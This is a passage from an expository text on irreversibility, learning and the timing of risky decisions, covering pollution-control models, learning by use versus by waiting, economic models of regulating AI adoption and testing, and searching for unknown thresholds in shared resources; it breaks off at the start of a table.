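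The prospect of learning reduces early control in the first version and increases it in the second. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) had the second in mind in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. A town that controls pollution and then learns that its lake was never close to irreversible damage can start polluting again, but a town that waits may lose its trout permanently. Their argument for early control assumes that the town can later stop paying for pollution control. If the town has already built a treatment plant, shutting it down saves only the running costs.

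Most real policies combine the two. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996), a study of pollutants that accumulate, describes a tension between emitting too little for fear of lasting damage and investing too little in controls for fear of wasting money. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) summarises an earlier Kolstad model in which the pollutant never decays. In that model, faster learning lowers first-period emissions if controls involve no sunk cost, as in the 1974 results. If at least part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower them.

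Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example of the comparison. A government can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a one-time, unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years this harm will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal chances. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the pollutant decays each year. Ending emissions now avoids harm worth $2.5 billion, so it has a net benefit of $0.5 billion in an ordinary cost-benefit test.

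If the government waits ten years and acts only if the harm has risen, delaying the $2 billion and possibly never spending it is worth $1.330 billion. The extra pollution costs $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. If 1% of the pollutant decays each year instead of 2%, the extra pollution costs $1.492 billion, and acting at once is better by $162 million. Pindyck notes that 2% is too high for greenhouse gases, for which the consensus was nearer 0.5%, and too low for acid in lakes. At 0.5%, acting at once is better by about $330 million under his formula. His other figures are illustrative, so the example is more useful for showing how the answer depends on the pollutant's persistence than for judging climate policy.

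Widening the range of possible harm to $0 or $40 a ton, with the same average, makes waiting better by $506 million. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", meaning that the value of waiting depends on the regret the government avoids if the harm turns out to be small. This reverses the wild-land case, where only the bad outcome mattered, because here the irreversible step is adopting the control. The principle depends on keeping the average fixed. If only the worst case gets worse, the average harm rises, and so does the cost of waiting.

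In his 1998 paper, Pindyck assumed that information arrives continuously and that the harm per ton moves up and down at random forever. Under that assumption, the government should wait until the harm is well above the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the policy. With a 4% discount rate and no trend in the harm, his formula raises that level by a factor of about 1.4 if the harm typically moves by 10% a year, and by a factor of 2 if it moves by 20%. How long the pollutant lasts affects the level set by the ordinary test but not the factor.

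In most climate models, expected learning has little effect on emission cuts or makes them smaller. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet either of Epstein's conditions, so theory alone could not determine whether expected learning calls for larger or smaller cuts. In the working-paper version, they adapted an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, countries should cut emissions less today if they expect better information about the damage. Cutting less means continuing the risky activity, so this result favours act-then-learn.

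Other modellers, including William Nordhaus, and Manne and Richels, found that learning made little or no difference. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be because many of these models have no irreversibility constraint and use a logarithmic utility function (the case a = 1), for which the two effects cancel out. If so, the finding may result from the modellers' choice of function.

Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, describes the irreversibility of control costs as often stronger than that of environmental damage. He includes political inflexibility in control costs, since a policy that governments find hard to repeal is a commitment even if the equipment is cheap. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because the two irreversibilities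 have opposing effects.

A government can design its controls to reduce the conflict between acting early and staying flexible. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* reports simulations in which a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. A tax with an end date lets a government start cutting emissions early without committing itself to cuts it may not need.

### Sunstein's objection

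If controls can be irreversible too, irreversibility may not distinguish one choice from another, a problem the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Time runs in one direction, so nearly every choice, including the choice to hold back, is irreversible in some respect. A regulator who delays a new medicine can approve it next year but cannot bring back the patients who died in the meantime. A rule against irreversible steps would therefore forbid both approving the medicine and delaying it.

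Sunstein proposed that when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. He objects to people who count irreversible losses on only one side of a decision.

Irreversible losses differ in size and in which later choices they rule out. The planner who left her land wild for a period permanently lost the first-period gain of 2, which the calculation already counts against waiting. But she kept the chance to respond to the news, which was worth 4.8 and which developing would have removed. Any permanent loss counts against the action that causes it, but it reduces the value of information only if it also removes a choice that the planner might want once she knows more.

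Delaying a medicine can cause deaths without taking away the regulator's ability to approve it later. Those deaths may outweigh everything else, and then she should approve it for that reason. Delay does take away that ability if the opportunity expires, for example if the only firm able to make the medicine would close in the meantime. She then faces irreversible effects on both sides and has to estimate both, as Pindyck did with the sunk cost of controls and the lasting harm of pollution.

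This reply works better in theory than in practice, because the regulator has to put numbers on harms that nobody has seen yet. Even without good numbers, she can ask what she would want to do after bad news, whether she would still be able to do it, and what losses it would cause. If a hillside above a half-full reservoir has started to move, for example, she would want to lower the water, but lowering it quickly can itself trigger the slide.

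## Learning by waiting and learning by use

The examples so far involve learning by waiting, where information comes with time or testing, regardless of how much of the risky activity takes place. In learning by use, information comes only from carrying out the activity. For example, geologists can't judge the stability of some hillsides until water covers their base.

In 1984 A. M. Freeman and, independently, J. R. Miller and F. Lad pointed out that the argument for holding back changes when the information comes only from development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*. They accepted, as Fisher and Krutilla had in 1983, that this strengthens the case for some development, but disputed how often the situation arises and how much development it would justify.

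### A pilot on a tenth of the land

Take the planner from the worked example again. Developing all her land now earns 2, and having it developed in the next period is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 or −12 with a probability of 0.4. This time, waiting teaches her nothing. But if she develops a tenth of the land now, which she can't undo, she will know the true state before she decides about the rest. The pilot is worth

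0.2 + (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 1.2) = 5.72

The 0.2 is a tenth of the first-period gain. After the pilot, she develops everything in the good state and is left with a tenth of the loss in the bad state. The pilot's expected value is higher than the 3.2 from developing everything now or the 1.2 from waiting without news, so she should run it, even though it is irreversible and may do harm.

If the pilot is uninformative, it is worth only 0.2 + 1.2, or 1.4. The planner is left with her prior, under which she should have developed everything at once. With a less favourable prior, such as a 0.4 chance of the good state, she should instead have left the land alone. That would be worth 0, compared with −1.2 for developing everything and −0.12 for the uninformative pilot.

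The 5.72 is a weighted average. She commits a tenth of the land before she knows the state, at the 3.2 rate, and decides about the other nine tenths once she knows it, at the 6 rate. Information is useful only for land she hasn't committed, so if a pilot of any size would reveal the state, the smallest one is best. Freeman assumed something close to this, that any development gives full information and zero development gives none.

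Fisher and Hanemann replied that the answer depends on what they called the information production function, which gives the amount learned for each amount developed. Suppose the chance that a pilot reveals the state equals the share of the land it covers. A 10% pilot is then worth 1.83, far less than developing everything. The best pilot is worth 3.61, but it covers about 71% of the land, which is hardly a small start. If instead a pilot reveals nothing until it covers half the land, the best pilot covers half and is worth 4.6. The case for starting small depends on learning most of what there is to learn from the first few hectares.

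Fisher and Hanemann discussed how often development is the only way to learn, using the example of oil off the California coast. Nobody knows whether an offshore structure holds oil in commercial quantities until somebody drills exploratory wells, and drilling is part of the development. The uncertainty in that example concerns the benefits, but they argued that in most of the cases to which economists had applied quasi-option value, it concerned environmental costs. Scientists usually reduce that uncertainty through separate research, such as botanists' studies of wild plants, which counts as learning by waiting.

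That argument is good for plants but less convincing where the cost depends on how people or rocks respond to the activity itself. Economists who have modelled AI disagree about which case applies. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as saying of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The best-known economic model assumes the opposite.

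### If evidence comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Every sector using it would then suffer continuing damage. Most could return to the old technology, but some would be stuck. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students. The damage is proportional to the new technology's quality, because a language model that writes better also writes better disinformation.

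Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is. If it is, it arrives at a constant rate λ, the chance per year. Each year without a disaster lowers μ by Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The important assumption is that λ doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, so society would learn about the harmful uses just as fast if nobody used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, but not an unreasonable one, since people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

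Let Q_O and Q_N be the qualities of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. A sector that switches produces αQ_N instead of Q_O, and if a disaster strikes it suffers damage of δQ_N a year. The chance that it is stuck is η. It should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with it after a disaster this year. Society's current estimate of the hazard rate is μλ, and η is the chance that the sector can't go back to the old technology. The bracket is the present value of what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's output plus the new technology's damage, net of the new technology's output, in every future year.

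As years pass without bad news, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so every sector eventually reaches a date when it should switch. Sectors where misuse would do little damage switch before dangerous ones. Deployment is therefore staggered, but a sector that switches in year 20 gives no evidence about one that switches in year 25. In effect, each sector has its own gate, which opens once enough time has passed without bad news.

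### Forty years or sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20% prior probability that a disaster is coming, an expected wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance of being stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt a new technology that improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The working-paper draft, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), has the same figures.

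Surprisingly, it is optimal to adopt a better, faster-growing technology more slowly. A yearly loss that grows at rate g_N has a present value of 1/(ρ − g_N) times its current size, where ρ is the discount rate. With a 4% discount rate, that is about 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%, so being stuck with a harmful technology is far worse if it grows fast. Faster growth also increases the technology's total future benefits, but a short delay gives up only the first years of them. As g_N approaches ρ, optimal adoption falls towards zero.

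The effect takes time to appear. Under the formula, the first sector should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because the faster one becomes worth using sooner. From about year 22, the slower technology should be in more sectors than the faster one. By year 43, it should be in every sector, while the faster one should be in only 37% of them.

The result also holds only if the damage is large. If a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the new technology produces there (δ below α), faster growth speeds up adoption instead, because keeping the technology in that sector would be worthwhile in the long run anyway. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

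The 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman say there is a huge amount of uncertainty about the parameters. They set the prior by doubling the 10% median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they were also interested in lesser disasters. Their assumptions also keep the loss from waiting small. The two technologies start at equal quality, so switching gains nothing in the first year, and the gap then grows by only 0.6% or 1.8% a year. If the slower-growing technology started out 20% better than the old one, the same formula would have the first sector switch after about 3 years instead of 18, and the last after about 35 instead of 43.

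The speed of learning matters more. If a coming disaster would show itself in 2 years on average instead of 20, full adoption would take under 12 years. Nobody has measured λ for AI, so a planner using this model would have to start by guessing it.

### Firms that bear part of the harm

A private firm uses the same rule, but replaces the social damage δ with the part γ that falls on itself. Since γ is smaller, the firm switches too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting private damage to the square root of social damage, so if social damage is four times output, the firm bears damage of twice output. Under the formula, firms would finish adopting the slower-growing technology after about 30 years instead of 43, and the faster-growing one after about 40 instead of 59.

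Firms may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order. For example, social media companies might profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. They would then be among the first to adopt the technology, when society would want them to be among the last.

The government can correct both errors with a tax on use before any disaster, set separately for each sector at

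μλη × (δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

The tax equals the expected harm that the firm ignores. For a sector with a social damage of 4 and a private damage of 2, the tax in the slower-growth case starts at about 71% of what the sector would produce with the new technology and falls to about 30% after 20 years without a disaster. In theory, a tax on damage after the disaster would give firms the same incentive, but firms might not believe it would be imposed, since by then every firm that could stop using the technology would have done so.

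A tax that varies by sector requires detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A uniform tax requires less, but it only delays adoption and can't change the order in which sectors adopt. To change the order, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors whose potential social damage is below some level can choose freely and the rest may not use the technology until a set date. The term usually means a place for supervised trials, but here it means a group of exempt sectors. They prove that some such rule always improves on no regulation, and that combining it with a uniform tax is better than either alone. They also see this as support for the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on uses it classes as high-risk.

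Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might itself teach people about misuse or safe use. They suggest this could justify experiments in a few sectors but leave the question to future work.

### If evidence comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, took it up. There are two periods, and in each the planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit, and if AI is harmful, which has a prior probability μ, it also does damage d per unit, with d larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that she receives a warning before the second period equals x₁, her adoption in the first. With no adoption she can never be warned, and with full adoption she is certain to be. If no warning comes, her probability of harm falls to

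μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + (1 − μ)]

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the discount factor is 0.9, so a gain in the second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the same gain in the first. Without learning, the planner adopts fully if μ is below 1/4 and not at all if μ is above 1/4.

Suppose first that she can reverse adoption. If she adopts fully, she gains b − μd in the first period, and then knows the truth. She keeps AI only if it is harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is now the discount factor. Full adoption is therefore worth it when

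μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9 ≈ 0.39

Between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner expects AI to do more harm than good this period and should adopt it anyway, for the sake of what she will learn. (The January 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would put the limit at 0.61. That can't be right, because at a prior of 0.5 full adoption loses 1 now and gains 0.45 later.)

In this model she shouldn't start small. At a prior of 0.3, full adoption is worth 0.43, half adoption is worth 0.125, and adoption by a quarter of users loses about 0.03. Adoption by a tenth also loses, because hearing no warning from so few users wouldn't change her mind. The chance of a warning grows in proportion to use, so there are no diminishing returns that would favor a small trial. Gans's argument for speed and Freeman's argument for a token amount of development both rely on learning by use, and they differ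 only in the information production function.

Now suppose that she can't reverse adoption, so x₂ can't be lower than x₁. If she is willing to expand when no warning comes, the expected value of the two periods is

(x₁ + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x₁(1 − x₁)

The product x₁(1 − x₁) contains the whole conflict. More adoption makes a warning more likely, through x₁, but leaves less for the warning to save, through 1 − x₁. At full adoption she is certain to learn the truth and can do nothing about it. Setting the slope to zero gives

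x₁ = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

At a prior of 0.2, this comes to 0.69. (The printed formula in Gans's draft contains another error here and would give 0.94.) At 0.28 it is 0.42. At 0.3 the formula gives 0.38, but the total value is then negative, so she should adopt nothing. She adopts fully only if the prior is below about 0.15, and adoption drops from about 0.41 to zero when the prior passes 0.286.

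Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", his version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. A laboratory has a fixed probability of detecting any harm, however many people use AI. If adoption is reversible, the planner doesn't need to change her first-period choice, because that choice doesn't affect what she will learn or what she can do about it. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning can only make her adopt more slowly. The table shows his conclusions and the amounts they imply in the example, assuming the laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting any harm. "Optimistic" means a prior below 0.25, at which she would adopt without learning.

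| How she learns | Can she reverse adoption? | Effect of learning on first-period adoption | Prior 0.2 | Prior 0.28 | Prior 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | either | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| By use | yes | raises it, unless she is too pessimistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By use | no | lowers it if optimistic, may raise it if pessimistic | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0 |
| In the laboratory | yes | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
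| In the laboratory | no | lowers it if optimistic, none if pessimistic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are temporary. If the laboratory finds nothing, the planner adopts fully in the second period at all three priors, and would do so for any prior up to 0.4. Learning by full use supports adoption up to a prior of 0.39, so a laboratory that catches half of all harms would support it over about the same range, one period later and without exposing anyone in the meantime. The case for learning by use therefore depends a good deal on how many harms the laboratory misses.

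According to Gans, laboratory results carry over when the process under study works the same way outside the laboratory, as it largely does for drugs and building materials. They carry over less well when people change their behaviour in response. A laboratory study might find that generative AI makes homework harder to assess and demotivates students, yet miss the new ways of learning that would develop around it. A short trial could also make a social media algorithm look harmless when it would do damage after millions of people had adjusted to it. Gans concludes that such cases call for faster adoption, with regulators ready to intervene. That follows if they can still intervene by then, which is the case in the reversible row of his table.

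Gans also considers spending to reduce the damage, for example on cyber-security or on trusted archives that make forged records easy to expose. Such spending lowers the expected damage from adoption, but it also reduces the value of finding out about harm, so it does not always favour faster adoption. When adoption is reversible and learning comes from use, a planner who has invested heavily in protection has less reason to speed up adoption in order to learn about harm.

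In Gans's model the information is all bad news, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, and every user is equally likely to reveal a problem. A planner who could choose her users would do better, since a few thousand people trying to break a system may find more problems than a million using it to write emails.

### Testing before release

If releasing the AI to a small group could reveal the harm, the planner at a prior of 0.3 would get 0.63 instead of 0.43. She would lose almost nothing in the first period and still avoid the harmful kind of AI in the second. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that a developer can beta test an algorithm by offering it to a limited group of users to measure the harm to society, and that even a vanishingly small test reveals that harm perfectly.

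If expected harm is low, it is best to release to everyone at once, because a test postpones the benefits. If it is high, it is best to test on as few people as possible and release only if the result is good. A planner counts the harm to all N households and to the developer. The developer counts only the harm to itself, which is the same as one household's, so it starts testing at a level of expected harm N + 1 times as high as the planner's. Real developers also worry about lawsuits and reputation, but their threshold is still plausibly higher than a planner's.

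Guerreiro and colleagues asked which rules would close the gap. Requiring approval after a test is not enough, because the developer also chooses how novel to make its algorithm and will still make it too risky. Full liability for harm works, but a developer can't pay more than it has. If liability is capped at its revenue, the developer makes the right decision once test results are in, because an algorithm that would cost it all its revenue isn't worth selling. Before the test, though, it releases too readily, because the cap limits what it would pay in the worst outcomes. Mandatory testing combined with limited liability comes close to the best outcome, and the only loss is a short delay for algorithms that didn't need a test. Unexpectedly, the planner may want a more novel algorithm than the market would produce, because she can test it and withdraw it.

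The 2026 version drops the assumption that a tiny test reveals everything. The chance of learning now rises with the number of testers, quickly at first and then more slowly, until some number κ makes it certain. Because the first few testers teach so much, some testing is always worthwhile when release to everyone is not. The best share of κ to test is

(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of 1

Here α, which is below 1, sets how quickly returns diminish (it is unrelated to Acemoglu and Lensman's α), and Λ is the expected gain from the information divided by the expected loss from serving users now. If α is 0.5 and only a release to the whole population is certain to produce the information, a planner with a Λ of 0.5 tests on about 6% of the population and has a 25% chance of learning something. A developer ignores most of the harm, so it has a higher Λ and tests on more people than it should.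 With a Λ of 1, it would test on 25% of the population, and the test could amount to releasing too widely too soon.

In this version, even an informative test leaves some doubt, because short-run effects are only a noisy guide to long-run effects. If the remaining uncertainty is large, a developer may reasonably withdraw an algorithm even if it did little measured harm.

The 2026 version also changes the policy conclusion. If developers believe harm is less likely than the regulator does, even uncapped liability fails, because they expect to owe little in damages. A tax based on expected harm could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimists. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a test on a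 limited number of users. After a test, it decides whether the developer may release the algorithm widely or must withdraw it. This rule achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. Approval failed in the 2023 version but works here, partly because the main model starts with an existing algorithm, so the developer no longer chooses its novelty.

The rule combines a gate with a small step. The regulator forbids wide release until evidence exists, but permits limited use to produce that evidence. (Other economists have proposed a limit on use that rises as evidence accumulates.) Guerreiro and colleagues give the recent example of Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026 to learn what risks it posed before wider deployment. They say that when they first presented their work, people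 often found it implausible that a firm would do this.

Their result depends on measuring welfare by the planner's beliefs. By that measure, a regulator who is too pessimistic imposes the optimum even when it blocks a harmless algorithm. They also treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, which removes any reason to test, since nobody will act on the result. This describes a release that commits everyone at once, but not an irreversible pilot like the planner's tenth of the land, which was worth 5.72 because she could still decide about the other nine tenths.

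### What a company's own pilot teaches

Businesses often pilot AI, but mostly to learn about something other than harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better models. A pilot beats waiting only when the skills the firm builds, such as preparing its data and redesigning its work, are worth more than the pilot costs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. Tewari, who works for a venture investor, also finds that faster progress in AI can delay full deployment, because a firm that installs today's system may capture only part of later improvements. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion, but Tewari's rests on the firm's private returns and doesn't consider harm to outsiders.

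A firm that runs a pilot to fit a chatbot into its customer service learns little about whether the chatbot spreads false information or helps criminals, unless someone decided beforehand to measure those things. A thousand such pilots could succeed and leave μ almost unchanged.

Even a pilot designed to measure harm can show nothing about a harm that begins only above the level of use it covers.

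## Searching for a threshold whose position is unknown

When nobody knows where a threshold lies, a planner knows only that the levels she has already tried without crossing it are safe. The highest such level is the known-safe level. If she goes higher and nothing happens, she learns that the new level is safe too, but nothing about how much further she can go. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, compares the problem to blowing up a balloon. People have seen enough balloons to have a good idea of what size is safe, but nobody knows when a particular balloon will burst.

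In the simplest version of the problem, small steps have no advantage, and the planner should take either one step or none.

### One step or none

Let L(x) be the probability, before anyone has tried anything, that the threshold lies above x. A planner who knows that s is safe can rule out every position below s, and Bayes' rule scales up the remaining positions in proportion. Her chance of surviving a move from s to x is therefore

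L(x) / L(s)

This is the share of the remaining prior that lies beyond the new level.

Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that the activity yields an annual benefit equal to its level, and that crossing the threshold ends all benefits permanently. The probability L(x) that the threshold is above x is then 1 − x. If 0.2 is known to be safe, the chance of moving to 0.5 without crossing the threshold is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The expected annual benefit of that move is 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125, compared with 0.2 for staying. The expected annual benefit of moving to any level x is x(1 − x)/0.8, which is highest at 0.5.

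She could instead go to 0.35 this year and to 0.5 next year. The first move succeeds with probability 0.65/0.8 = 0.8125, and the second then succeeds with probability 0.5/0.65, or about 0.769. Their product is 0.625 again, because the 0.65 cancels. Taking two steps is therefore no safer than taking one, and it lowers her expected payoff in the first year from 0.3125 to 0.284.

The same argument covers every sequence of steps. In any year of any plan, the expected payoff is at most x(1 − x)/0.8, where x is the highest level she has tried by then. This is never more than 0.3125, which a planner who goes straight to 0.5 can expect every year. If she is already at 0.5 or above, any rise lowers her expected payoff, so she should stay where she is.

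The stop at 0.35 is useless because, like some of the dam surveys, it can't change her decision. If she survives at 0.35, she goes on to 0.5 as planned, and if she doesn't, she has no decision left to make. Diekert calls this "affirmative" learning. The working-paper version, *Threatening Thresholds* (Diekert, 2015), describes people walking towards a cliff in pitch darkness, who gain nothing by splitting the distance into stages.

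Each safe step makes the next step of the same size riskier. At 0.2, a further rise of 0.01 has a 1.25% chance of crossing the threshold. The chance is 2% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.8, because the range that could still contain the threshold has shrunk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none will ever come.

The target of 0.5 depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no threshold exists between 0 and 1, and that 1 is the highest level the activity can reach. The planner at 0.2 should then go all the way to 1 in one step, with a 44% chance of losing everything. This seemingly reckless choice is best partly because the model counts only the activity's own payoff as lost in a catastrophe. If crossing the threshold also destroys other things worth D a year, the best target in the original example falls from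 0.5 to (1 − D)/2. If D is 0.6, she should stay at 0.2.

Diekert proved the general result for any payoff that rises with use at a constant or diminishing rate, assuming that the risk of the next small step doesn't fall as the known-safe level rises. If any experiment is worthwhile, the planner should make it immediately and only once, because she faces the same total risk whenever she makes it and would rather have the benefits sooner. If it isn't worthwhile today, it won't be next year, since she will have learned nothing new. In his main version she still collects the payoff in the year she crosses the threshold, which slightly raises the target in the worked example, to 0.52 with a discount factor of 0.95. The result also holds if the collapse comes some time after the crossing.

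Diekert also found that the best step gets smaller as the known-safe level rises: "the more the decision maker knows, the less she wants to learn." This is because someone who already has a lot stands to gain less and lose more.

### If news is coming from elsewhere

In Diekert's model, the planner can learn about the threshold only by experimenting. He justifies this assumption for cases where people have already learned all they can from similar resources. He does not model ways to locate the threshold without risk, which he leaves to future work, but the worked example can be extended to include them.

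Suppose that a survey will reveal the exact position of the threshold in n years, and let b be 0.95^n, the weight that the planner gives today to a payoff at that time. If she moves to x now and survives, she earns x a year until the survey and can then move up to the threshold itself, which will on average be halfway between x and 1. She should choose x to maximise

(1 − b) × x(1 − x) + b × (1 − x²)/2

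and the solution is x = (1 − b)/(2 − b), unless that is below her known-safe level, in which case she should stay put.

She should stay at 0.2 if the survey is five years away or less, go to 0.29 if it is ten years away, and go to 0.39 if it is twenty years away. She should go to 0.5 only if no survey is coming. This is the irreversibility effect from the wild-land case, and it is strong in this example. When there is no sign that a threshold is near, learning by use has no value, but learning by waiting is more valuable because each year at a known-safe level gives up some payoff and adds no risk.

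### A range of resting points

In the worked example, a planner who starts at 0.2 ends at 0.5, while one who starts at 0.7 stays at 0.7. Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, studied this effect in coastal groundwater. Towns pump fresh water from an aquifer that rain refills. If the water table falls below an unknown critical level, seawater enters and may ruin the supply.

Without the seawater, there would be one best stock of water to settle at. Pumping gets more expensive as the water table drops, and at some point an extra litre today isn't worth the higher costs later. A planner who started above that stock would pump down to it, and one who started below would let the aquifer refill.

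The risk of seawater intrusion changes only the decision to lower the water table. Lowering it a little brings a gain but may trigger the intrusion. Raising it adds no safety, because the current level is already known to be safe. Tsur and Zemel therefore found an interval of stocks at which the planner should leave the stock unchanged. If she starts above the interval, she should pump down to its upper edge. If she starts below it, she should let the water rise to its lower edge, which is the stock she would have chosen had there been no seawater.

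Suppose that, in the worked example, higher levels of use bring rising costs, so that the yearly payoff is 1.6x − x², which is highest at 0.8. The threshold is still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best target for a planner who has to take a risk to reach it maximises (1.6x − x²)(1 − x), which gives 0.4. If she starts below 0.4, she should therefore move up to 0.4 in one step. If she starts above 0.8, she should come down to 0.8, because use beyond that level lowers the yearly payoff. She should stay where she is if she starts anywhere in the interval between 0.4 and 0.8.

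Now take two towns with separate aquifers and the same costs and beliefs, one using 0.45 and the other 0.7. The first would earn more at 0.7, 0.63 a year instead of 0.52. But it has only a 55% chance of getting there, so it should stay at 0.45. The second town would lose 0.11 a year by cutting back to 0.45 and would be no safer, so it should stay at 0.7. The second town's officials may have got there by ignoring a risk that they should never have taken. That doesn't make it right for them to go back now, nor does their good luck make it right for the first town to follow. (If the two aquifers were known to be alike, the second town's experience would show the first that 0.7 is safe, which is a different matter.)

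Economists call this dependence on the starting point hysteresis. Tsur and Zemel's *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* uses the term and extends the result to habitats that might suddenly collapse. Hysteresis means that an outsider can't judge whether a level of use is prudent without knowing how it came about. It also gives people an incentive to push ahead before anyone regulates them, since it may be best to stay at a level of use even if reaching it was a mistake.

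The size of the possible loss determines the width of the interval. If the planner knew the critical level, she would never cross it, and the size of the loss wouldn't matter. When she doesn't know it, a larger loss raises the upper edge, and if the loss is repairable but large enough, she should never lower the water table. If the loss is total and permanent, however, there is always some stock from which she should pump down. The users have little to lose because, in this model, an aquifer that nobody may pump is worth nothing to them.

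Groundwater can fall only gradually, so the planner in this model approaches her target slowly. But Tsur and Zemel show that nothing she observes before an intrusion can give her a reason to revise her original plan. If the critical level lies beyond her target, she will never find out that the plan was safe.

The interval exists only because a stock level that has been safe remains safe. Tsur and Zemel also considered events that chance conditions can trigger at any stock level, with a probability that may depend on that level. Staying at the same level is then risky too, and the interval shrinks back to a single resting point.

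### When several people share the risk

Diekert mainly studied the case in which several users draw on the same reservoir, total use above an unknown threshold ruins it for everyone, and no authority can enforce an agreement.

A user who takes more gets all the extra water this year, while everyone bears the added risk. Both effects encourage her to take too much. But if the expansion succeeds, the others also benefit from knowing that a higher level is safe, and she doesn't count their gain, which in theory could make users experiment too little. In Diekert's worked case the first two effects are stronger.

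In that case, each user's payoff is the square root of the water she consumes, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the total supply, which is 1, and the discount factor is 0.8. The table gives the results of his formulas when total use of 0.2 is known to be safe.

| Number of users | Total use after the one step | Chance the reservoir survives | Known-safe level at which they would not expand |
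|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 75% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 67% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 42% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.64 |

A planner acting for all the users would choose the first row however many users there were. Competition therefore raises the risk sharply, but users still take only one step, and they stop if the reservoir survives. A planner would then choose the same level of use, given the level they have reached. If the known-safe level is high enough at the start, users don't experiment at all, because fear of the threshold restrains them as an enforceable agreement would.

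Diekert says he chose an unrealistically low discount factor of 0.8 to magnify the effect. With 0.95, ten users would go to 0.47 and a single owner to 0.35, so the gap is much smaller when users are patient.

The figures are for what Diekert calls the cautious equilibrium, in which no user can gain by changing her choice if the others keep theirs. There is always an aggressive equilibrium too, in which each user expects the others to drain the reservoir and so takes what she can, and together they drain it. In Diekert's example, caution is still a user's better choice over a wide range of starting levels, even if she thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will be aggressive, but real people may do worse. He cites a laboratory study by Bochet and colleagues in which participants failed to settle on the cautious outcome in a similar game. He couldn't tell whether they had been allowed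 to talk to each other, which has helped in other experiments of this kind.

He also acknowledges that few real resources follow the pattern his model predicts, a single expansion followed by either collapse or steady use. He attributes this to features the model leaves out.

### Doubt and caution

Knowing less about the threshold doesn't always mean a planner should be more careful, as the worked example shows. In the table below, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the stated range, which is always centered on 0.6, and the planner starts at 0.2.

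| Range in which the threshold lies | Best level | Chance of crossing | Expected payoff a year |
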